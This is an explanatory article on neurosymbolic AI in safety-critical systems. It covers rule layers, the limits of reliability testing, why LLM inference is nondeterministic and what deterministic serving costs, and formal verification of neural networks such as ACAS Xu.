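# Neurosymbolic AI and deterministic guarantees in safety-critical systems

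## What is a neurosymbolic system, and why add rules to a neural network?

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a symbolic component, and the two jointly determine its output. The neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The symbolic component consists of statements in a formal language, such as logical rules, and procedures that draw conclusions from them or check whether something obeys them. Engineers propose such systems for aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear plants, mainly because a person can read a rule and work out in advance what it forbids, which nobody can do with millions of network parameters.

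A self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A programmer can't do this with rules alone, because no one knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2^256 forms, and *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) uses an image of that size to illustrate why purely logical systems scale badly to camera data. A network trained on labelled photographs is much better at recognising pedestrians. The decision that follows is simpler and can be written as one rule: if a pedestrian is in the car's path or the light ahead is red, the car stops.

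Once someone makes that line precise, it becomes a specification, which is a statement in logic or mathematics of what the system must or must not do. Making it precise means deciding, for example, how far ahead "in the path" reaches and how soon the car must be at rest. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) distinguishes safety requirements, under which the system never enters an unsafe state, from performance requirements, under which it reaches a desired state within a given time. "Never enter the crossing while someone is on it" is a safety requirement, while "Be stationary within four seconds of the light turning red" is a performance requirement. A car could satisfy either one while breaking the other.

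Researchers disagree about how much the word "neurosymbolic" covers. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a method only if it has explicit symbols with defined operations, and those operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or use. Their definition excludes a language model that only looks things up or calls an external tool. Chiatti and colleagues use a much broader definition that includes the game-playing program AlphaGo and networks trained to respect the equations of physics. The narrow definition is more useful for safety because it focuses attention on the operation that blocks unsafe behavior.

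*GURU* (2026) describes software that automates engineering simulations by dividing the work among three parts. Learned models propose and rank actions, a symbolic rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it runs, and validated physics is the final authority. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent over 100 cases. This figure measures usefulness to engineers and is not evidence about safety.

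### Where the symbols can enter

The rule about pedestrians and red lights can enter the car's software in four places.

Developers can introduce the rule during training by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that this quantity rises whenever the network drives on at a red light. The rule shapes the network's parameters, but the finished car runs the network without the rule.

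A rule can sit in the output layer, the last stage of the network, which assigns a probability to each possible action. Here a fixed piece of code sets the probability of "drive on" to zero whenever the network's intermediate outputs include a red light. Chiatti and colleagues mention the same technique for language models, where it forces the generated text to obey a grammar.

Another option is a monitor outside the network. This separate program reads the car's state and the network's proposed command, and substitutes braking if the command would break the rule. The network can have any design because the monitor checks only the network's commands, not how it produces them.

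Finally, developers can use symbols to analyze the network after training. A verification tool takes the trained parameters and tries to prove that the output obeys the rule for every input in a defined set. Developers use the result to decide whether to release the network, but the analysis doesn't change how the car drives. Under the strict definition of Mättas and colleagues, a network with only such a proof hardly counts as a neurosymbolic system.

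Chiatti and colleagues arrange these options along a spectrum they call Assurances. It runs from networks trained without any stated requirement to networks whose architecture makes a requirement true by design. For example, a network for molecules can be designed to give matching answers however the molecule is rotated. Designers can build in this geometric symmetry because they can write it down exactly. A rule like "stop for pedestrians" is harder to build in because it depends on what counts as a pedestrian.

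RAIL stands for Reasoning, Assurances, Interfacing and Learning. Reasoning ranges from a network's implicit pattern-following to formal deduction. Interfacing concerns how far people can put knowledge into a system and get explanations out of it, and Learning concerns how much of the behaviour comes from data rather than supplied knowledge. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. AlphaGo cannot play an illegal move, because its search considers only moves the rules allow, though a legal move can still lose the game. It also offers no explanation of why a move is promising.

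### Four properties behind one phrase

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls a system safety-critical if its failure would cause loss of life, damage to property or other unacceptable harm, such as harm to the environment. Writers on neurosymbolic AI often promise "deterministic" guarantees for such systems. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software that writes instructions for machine tools, cites the lack of "deterministic safety guarantees" in purely neural generation as a reason to move to neurosymbolic designs. The phrase combines several separate properties, and a system such as a car can have some of them without the others.

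One is repeatability, which is all that "deterministic" strictly means: the same complete input and internal state always produce the same output. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network which no longer learns is deterministic in this sense, as a mathematical function, so its mistakes are systematic. If the car's network misses a pedestrian in a particular image, it will miss that pedestrian every time it receives that image. A system can also be correct without being repeatable. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), which measures correctness and repeatability in AI agents, observes that "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible."

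Repeatability can even hide unsafe behavior. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations, and developers can make its output repeatable by choosing the most likely token at each step. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that this single output may look stable and harmless while a substantial share of the probability lies on unsafe alternatives that a tester never sees.

A perfectly repeatable network can still be unpredictable on similar inputs. It may detect a pedestrian in one video frame and miss her in the next, where her coat is slightly darker. Repeatability doesn't help much here, because a camera on a real road almost never records the same frame twice. Engineers want the decision to stay the same when small, irrelevant details change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call this robustness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and use "predictability"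 to mean how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. They tested fifteen language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. Many of the models handled failing tools well but had trouble when the same instruction was reworded.

To comply with a specification, a system must meet it in every situation it covers, including those nobody has tested. The system doesn't have to behave the same way each time, so a car that picks at random between two lawful routes still complies with the traffic rules. It doesn't have to be useful either, since a car that never leaves the garage obeys the rule about pedestrians.

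A system can comply with its specification and still be unsafe, because the specification may omit hazards or rest on false assumptions. The rule above doesn't cover cyclists, for example. It also assumes that the brakes work as the designers' model of the car predicts, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it is the right system to build, and a proof of compliance provides only verification.

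### What testing can show

Training a good network and then testing the car is a reasonable way to guard against mild failures, but guarding against catastrophic ones this way would take a prohibitive amount of testing. This is the first step in the argument for rule layers, the symbolic parts that check, restrict, repair or reject a network's outputs.

A deterministic program can have a failure rate because its inputs are random. Butler and Finelli explained this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software does not wear out, and in that sense it is simply correct or incorrect, but it receives a random sequence of inputs from its environment. Some of those inputs trigger its faults, so errors occur at random times. Pai expresses the same idea for trained networks in a formula, where the probability of failure is the sum of the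 probabilities of encountering each input the network gets wrong. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and its environment. It changes when a car moves from a dry city to a snowy one, even if the network's parameters stay the same.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, modelled a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with a small constant probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp). If λ is the hourly failure rate Kp, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours of testing is about e^(−λT).

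Now suppose the test ends without a failure. Low values of λ explain this easily and high values do not. The conventional cut-off at 95 percent confidence is the value of λ for which a clean test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If a system runs for T hours without failing, that supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as one in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). Showing that by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours.

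| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy under test | 1,000 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli's figures are even larger because they used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour mission, and calculated the expected time until the first failure. That time was more than 1.1 million years for one copy and 114 years for 10,000 copies.

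In aviation, the acceptable failure rate depends on how bad the outcome would be. Pai gives the example of a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Because the pilot remains the main safeguard, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a permitted rate of 10^-3 per hour (the top row of the table). A test campaign can demonstrate that rate. The case for rule layers is strong only where the permitted rate is very low and no competent human backs up the system.

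One attempted way around the arithmetic is to find and fix faults, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability dropped from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take more than 300,000 years. Each fix also produces a new program with no test record of its own.

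Another approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, two of them should fail together only about three times in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence allows, because programmers find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at the required level, because that would again take an impossible amount of testing.

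Simulation is the more promising alternative, and cheaper computing has made it more practical since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their own similar argument from twenty years earlier and accept that developers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator resembles the world and whether the program that marks the answers is trustworthy. I consider this a serious limit for a camera-driven car, because the images that matter most are the ones nobody thought to simulate.

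Road vehicles give the same result in miles. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the failure-free distance that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from a RAND Corporation study. That study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that developers might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions, so test-driving alone cannot show that the cars are safe before they go on sale. Ladkin, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, finds nothing outdated in the questions or the calculations, and notes that the conclusions match those of Butler and Finelli. Cars already in service add more miles of evidence, but the public bears the risk while they do.

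### From the limits of testing to a rule layer

Testing cannot exclude rare failures, and neither can a training penalty for breaking a rule. The penalty is a soft constraint, so the network can trade compliance against other goals. A car that runs one red light in a million approaches adds almost nothing to the average penalty, and training may well find a larger gain elsewhere. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Belle and Marcus also note that a trained network may not obey the knowledge its developers wrote into the penalty.

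Enforcement needs a component between the network's proposal and the action, and the argument is that people can verify this component because it is small. In the simplest version of the car, the rule layer receives two yes-or-no signals (pedestrian, red light) and a proposed command (drive or brake). That makes eight combinations, which anyone can check by hand. A real layer must also handle speeds and braking distances, but it still doesn't need to represent comfort, route planning or traffic flow. Hobbs and colleagues make this point about runtime assurance, which pairs a monitor with a backup controller. They say that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when they replace that controller.

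The safety argument does not depend on neural networks being poor reasoners. Belle and Marcus also argue that larger models will not overcome their weaknesses in reasoning, but that claim is much more contestable, and one can reject it and still accept the safety argument. Even a network that is right 99.999 percent of the time falls far short of a catastrophic-failure target if it makes ten decisions a second.

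The rule layer is itself software, so Butler and Finelli's argument applies to it too. Testing cannot show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, so its credibility has to come from proof. Littlewood and Strigini describe proof as evidence that a program is perfect, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below some number. They complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

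The other weak point is multiplying failure rates. Suppose the network proposes something dangerous once in 100,000 hours and the rule layer misses one such proposal in 10,000. Together they would fail at a rate of 10^-9 per hour, which is the aviation figure. But this assumes that the two fail independently, and they will not if both rely on the same camera in the same fog. Even though the eight-line check is flawless, it is useless when the signal for "pedestrian" is wrong. A rule layer is most useful where its inputs are simple and come from well-understood sensors, such as altitude or speed, and least useful where it has to rely on a network to identify what is on the road.

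### How the field described itself in 2026

Marra and colleagues' paper came out of an October 2026 workshop supported by CNRS, the French national research agency. Safety is only one of the aims they list. Explicit knowledge might allow smaller models that learn from less data, which they call a research hypothesis. Symbolic solvers can also handle problems with millions of variables, far beyond what a network could learn by imitating people. If the symbols mean what people think they mean, a user can trace which symbols led to a decision and correct a wrong one, although the trace does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols.

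According to Marra and colleagues, a symbolic layer can check each output while the system runs, but the resulting guarantee is relative to the formal specification and to assumptions about perception and the environment. Where full certification isn't possible, they suggest probability bounds, certificates for individual components, or guarantees that hold only within stated operating conditions. They consider it an open research question when guarantees on the parts extend to the whole system.

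They also answer three objections that they regard as misconceptions. One is that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly enough for training to compute which way to adjust it. Only the network needs such gradients. In one method, a logic program finds symbols that fit both the rules and the known answer, and the network then learns from those symbols as if they were ordinary labels. Another objection is that neurosymbolic methods must treat symbols as statistically independent, as if a pedestrian at a crossing gave no information about the traffic light. Some models make this assumption, but others represent the dependence directly.

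The remaining objection is that the methods cannot scale. Exact probabilistic reasoning over rules is intractable in the worst case. Approximation helps a great deal, and researchers have used it to train protein-design systems on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. But approximation can weaken a guarantee, so a method that works well as a training signal may not be enough for a safety-critical system, which needs a check that holds on every output.

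Chiatti and colleagues find that industry has been building rough versions of these systems for a decade. Commercial products surround their networks with ordinary code that enforces business rules and technical limits, and assurances remain the hardest part to get right. The RAIL principles are qualitative and do not yet offer a way to measure progress on this. The paper calls for formal definitions and concrete metrics.

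Neither group presents rules as harmless. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can degrade performance or push a system towards outputs unlike anything in its data. They add that a network can satisfy a rule while attaching the wrong meaning to its symbols, for instance by labelling pedestrians as "red light", since both lead to a stop. A rule that the car must never cross a solid line would be too restrictive if a cyclist fell directly ahead and the only free space was on the other side of the line. The rule layer would block the network's proposed swerve, even though it was working exactly as its designers had proved it would.

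## Does a repeatable neural network behave safely?

In principle, a trained network that no longer learns is repeatable. Language models are easy to test for this, because anyone can send one the same question many times and compare the answers. The answers often differ, even with every deliberate source of randomness switched off. Engineers now understand why and can make the answers identical, but doing so slows the model and doesn't make the answers more correct.

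### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely lower-scoring tokens are to be drawn. At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score, so any remaining variation must come from the scores.

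The scores vary because networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 after each addition and ends with 1000. If it adds in pairs instead, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

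Language models add up very long lists of numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs) split the work among many cores. When a model generates text, its standard code combines the partial sums in a set order, whichever core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. It then rejected a popular explanation for why a model's output can vary between runs, which was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of the additions.

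That order depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests from different users in batches because this uses the GPU far more efficiently. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two cores and rows of four numbers. If a single row arrives, the cores share it, and each adds one pair. If four rows arrive, each core takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. On the three-digit machine, the row 1000, 4, 4, 4 would therefore sum to 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one. The server is still deterministic given everything its users have sent, but each user supplies only part of that input and cannot see the rest.

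These rounding differences are usually tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in Qwen3-8B. At step 280 of an answer, one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which changed the chosen token. Batch size is the main source of such differences, but here the model was handling one request at a time. The variation came from the default routine for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, on the GPU being used, and it stopped when the researchers disabled the routine.

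Once one token differs between two runs, it becomes part of the model's input and can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one at a time and then in changing batches. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the second.

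In the best-known demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 completions were identical.

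Both birthplaces are right, so that difference is harmless, but some others aren't. Qi and colleagues also tested 188 requests for a model to call an outside program, and changing the batch altered the call in two of them. An agent connected to real equipment would have acted differently because of another user's request.

This is mostly a problem for shared servers. A network in a car that processes one camera frame at a time on fixed hardware avoids the main cause because its batch contains no other users' requests. Its developers would still have to check for faults like the one in the attention routine.

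### What a fixed order costs

The usual remedy is batch-invariant computation. Programmers rewrite the kernels, the GPU routines that add numbers, so that each request's numbers are added in the same order regardless of batch size. In the two-core example, the kernel must either always split a row or never do so. Always splitting creates needless work when the server is busy, while never splitting leaves a core idle when it is quiet.

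Thinking Machines Lab timed Qwen3-8B generating 1,000 short answers on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, or 61.5 percent longer than the standard version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* compares that figure with an average slowdown of 34.35 percent for SGLang, another serving program, on the same model. That average covers two of the three attention routines tested, and including the third raises it to about 39 percent. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

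Later measurements cover larger models and busier servers. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of both programs. Some researchers report lost throughput and others report added time. These percentages are not interchangeable, because a server that does 36 percent less work per second needs 56 percent more time for the same job. The table converts all results to added time.

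| Measured by | Model | Deterministic mode of | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | vLLM (prototype) | 61.5% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | SGLang | 34.35% on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SGLang | 32–56% |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | vLLM | 118–150% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | vLLM | up to 285% |
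| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | SGLang and vLLM | 67–930% |

The highest figures in the last row come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate how much the arithmetic itself slows the server. The modes also slow down requests from users who never asked for repeatability. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

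### Cheaper ways to get the same result

LLM-42 and CoRun both keep the fast kernels and rely on the fact that most of them add numbers in an order that depends only on the batch size, not on a request's position in the batch.

LLM-42 generates tokens in ordinary, changing batches, then checks them by replaying a fixed-size window of recent tokens, for example 64, in a pass whose shape never varies. Tokens that match go to the user. At the first mismatch, the software keeps the replay's token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. Replaying takes little time because the model can process many known tokens in parallel, whereas it must generate new ones one at a time. Only requests that a user has marked go through the check, so in the eleven-request test the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

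CoRun needs no checking. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in a batch that always has the same number of places (256 in the tests), filling empty places with dummy tokens. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on the standard system, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy tokens waste computation when traffic is light, and with a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

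The two groups disagree about how LLM-42 performs when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their throughput tests, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18 percent of its tokens on Qwen3-8B but 45 percent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. In that model, a rounding difference may send a token through different parts. The baseline has also become faster. Xin and colleagues report that SGLang's deterministic mode runs 1.76 times as fast in a newer version as in the one underlying LLM-42.

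Two newer systems reduce the overhead further. BlockLock fixes the size and layout of the batch around a protected request, so other users' prompts can change without affecting the request's arithmetic. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in batches of four, this added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to vLLM's standard time, although the overhead reached 43.5 percent in one code-editing test with a different software framework. Detent is based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server chooses among them according to the batch. It fixes the few values that determine this choice, which adds 4 to 17 percent on the two models in the last row of the table. The 61.5 percent figure was fair for a prototype in 2025, but repeatability now requires much less overhead in most of these tests.

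### Repeatability for the whole server

Along with other users' requests, the way a server processes a prompt can vary. It may cut a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier conversation that began the same way. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the system as a whole. The definition holds the model, number formats, hardware and software fixed. The system is then deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial random-number state get exactly the same scores and tokens at every position they both reach, whatever else the server is doing.

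The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang both fail this standard. Qin and colleagues tested each with two attention routines. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. The fourth, in SGLang, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens generated one by one and the same tokens processed as a block. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations produced mismatches in every category of test. LMSYS had earlier run 50 trials per test on Qwen3-8B, and each test gave the same output every time, so a mode that passes on one model can fail on another. The *Vosti* tests are also stricter because they compare raw scores, and many of these mismatches would leave the text unchanged.

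Vosti is a server with a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and it generates long answers at speeds similar to vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for some 14,000 lines of server code, and it assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave correctly.

### Repeatable mistakes

A server that answered every prompt with the same meaningless token would satisfy that definition, as Qin and colleagues point out. Real systems can also repeat their errors. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang's deterministic mode on 1,319 school mathematics problems, at three levels of server load. The model produced identical text at each level, so it got the same 84 problems wrong every time and scored 93.63 percent. In the standard mode, the text varied and the scores ranged from 93.71 to 94.01 percent.

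Choosing the most likely token every time, as a model does at temperature 0, does not always give the best answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents, including some about things the documents never mention. Overall accuracy was highest at a temperature above 0 in 40 percent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For most models, a higher temperature also reduced the rate of invented answers, though choosing a better model helped more.

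Developers can get repeatable answers without setting the temperature to 0. SGLang can derive its random draws from a seed, a number the user supplies, so that the same prompt and seed always produce the same draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a single fixed answer can hide unsafe ones, and therefore prefers stable probabilities and stable meaning to exact repeatability. The warning is a good reason not to judge a model by one answer per prompt. It is a weaker objection to repeatable software, because developers can use different seeds to sample many answers to a prompt and then reproduce any unsafe one.

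Safety tests should sample many answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts that looked safe after a few samples often turned out to fail occasionally when sampled more. If one answer in a hundred is harmful, three samples will miss the problem 97 percent of the time, and a tester needs about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

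Small changes in the input, like the pedestrian's slightly darker coat, can flip a repeatable network's answer because many tiny effects add up. A very simple pedestrian detector might take 10,000 pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, multiply each by +0.01 or −0.01, and report a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Suppose one image scores 0.05. If every pixel then shifts by 0.001, darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative, each shift lowers the total by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by 0.1, to −0.05. The detector no longer reports a pedestrian, although no human would notice any difference between the images. It still gives the same answer to each image every time. Random shifts of this size would mostly cancel out, so a flip like this takes an unlucky pattern or a deliberate one.

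Real networks are more complicated than this detector, and rounding also affects their outputs. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ranges of input change in language models. The smallest changes have no effect on the output. Somewhat larger changes trigger rounding errors that dominate the result and make outputs diverge. Still larger changes outweigh the rounding errors. A deterministic server makes each result in the middle range repeatable, but two almost identical inputs can still produce quite different outputs. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers a whole range of inputs, and engineers can produce such proofs for some networks.

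### Random choices that never break a rule

A car can choose its actions at random without ever breaking a rule, for example by picking between two lawful routes. Suppose instead that a car's software always takes the action with the highest probability. If the car approaches a red light and its network gives a probability of 0.6 to driving on, 0.3 to braking firmly and 0.1 to braking gently, the car will run the light every time.

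The output-layer rule sets the probability of "drive on" to zero, and the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. The software then picks between those two at random, so two identical approaches can end with different braking, but the software never chooses to drive on. Rounding errors can't bring that option back, because the rule removes it after the network has finished its calculation. This guarantee doesn't require repeatability, but it does require the car to recognise the red light.

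This works only if the probability of driving on at a red light is exactly zero. If training reduced it to one in a million per choice, a car making ten random choices a second would drive on about once every 28 hours of waiting at red lights.

### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability is most useful to the people who build and investigate these systems. Gond and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with certain batches, which are very hard to find if nobody can reproduce them. Repeatability also gives meaning to regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to see whether they have broken anything. In the mathematics experiment, server load alone changed the standard system's final answer on 33 of the 1,319 problems. A developer who updated that model and found 20 changed answers could attribute them to the update only if the server was repeatable.

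After an accident, investigators first want to know what the system did, and they can learn this from good records even if the model isn't repeatable. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with AI agents that develop trading strategies. Decisions were replayed from the model's saved proposals, so nobody had to run that model again. A language model acting as auditor could support a replay of all 44 decisions when the records were organized by stage of work, but of none when the same files were in no particular order or when it had only the final outputs.

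With a repeatable model, investigators can change one thing in the input, such as the glare in a camera image, and see whether that changes the decision. Xin and colleagues point out that an outside auditor can also rerun a request and compare the answers bit for bit to check that the logged one came from the stated model.

Investigators also need to save the responses from any outside tools a system uses. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that rerunning an agent against a live database whose contents have changed tests something different from rerunning it against the saved responses. It also warns against comparing only the final decisions, since an agent can reach the same decision through different steps.

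Hardware is a practical obstacle to replaying a crash, because the guarantees of CoRun, Vosti, BlockLock and Detent each hold for one fixed combination of model, software and hardware. Three years later, an investigator would need the camera recording, the same software versions and the same type of GPU. If the replay works, the network will miss the pedestrian again, and the engineers will have a reliable test for their fix.

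## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a chosen region, including inputs nobody has tested. They choose the region (for example, every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead) and state a property of the outputs (the network advises a turn). A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

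Verification can find failures that tests miss. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural networks to navigate to a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting anything. The five best never collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found situations in which each would hit a wall. By the same reasoning that gives a failure-rate bound of 3/T after T hours of testing, 100 clean trials support only a collision rate below about 3 percent. In a further experiment, the five networks had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

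### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Here is a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Trying a few values suggests this is true, but there are infinitely many to try.

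Bound propagation pushes the whole input range through the network, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because 1.5 lies inside it. Simple interval bounds don't account for the two units sharing an input. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

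Case splitting recovers this information. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y = x and lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero, so y = −x and again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the true range is 0 to 1 and the property holds.

Splitting works because the network becomes a linear formula once we know which units are on. But each unit has two states, so a network with n units can require up to 2^n cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

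Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 that joins its end points, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels out, so y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Bounds can also show that a unit's input is positive throughout the region, in which case the unit is always on and the verifier has one case fewer to consider. Most leading verifiers therefore compute bounds, split the problem in two if the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

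A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, since they failed to prove a true property of the two-unit network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to finish in a reasonable time.

### The aircraft that had to turn

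Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with about 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues handled networks with 300, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

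Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't exclude a bad advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that could exclude one. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities, and splits a unit into cases only after repeated attempts to avoid doing so. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

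Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on just one. Two of these are that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 hours in total. Another property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks after about 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.

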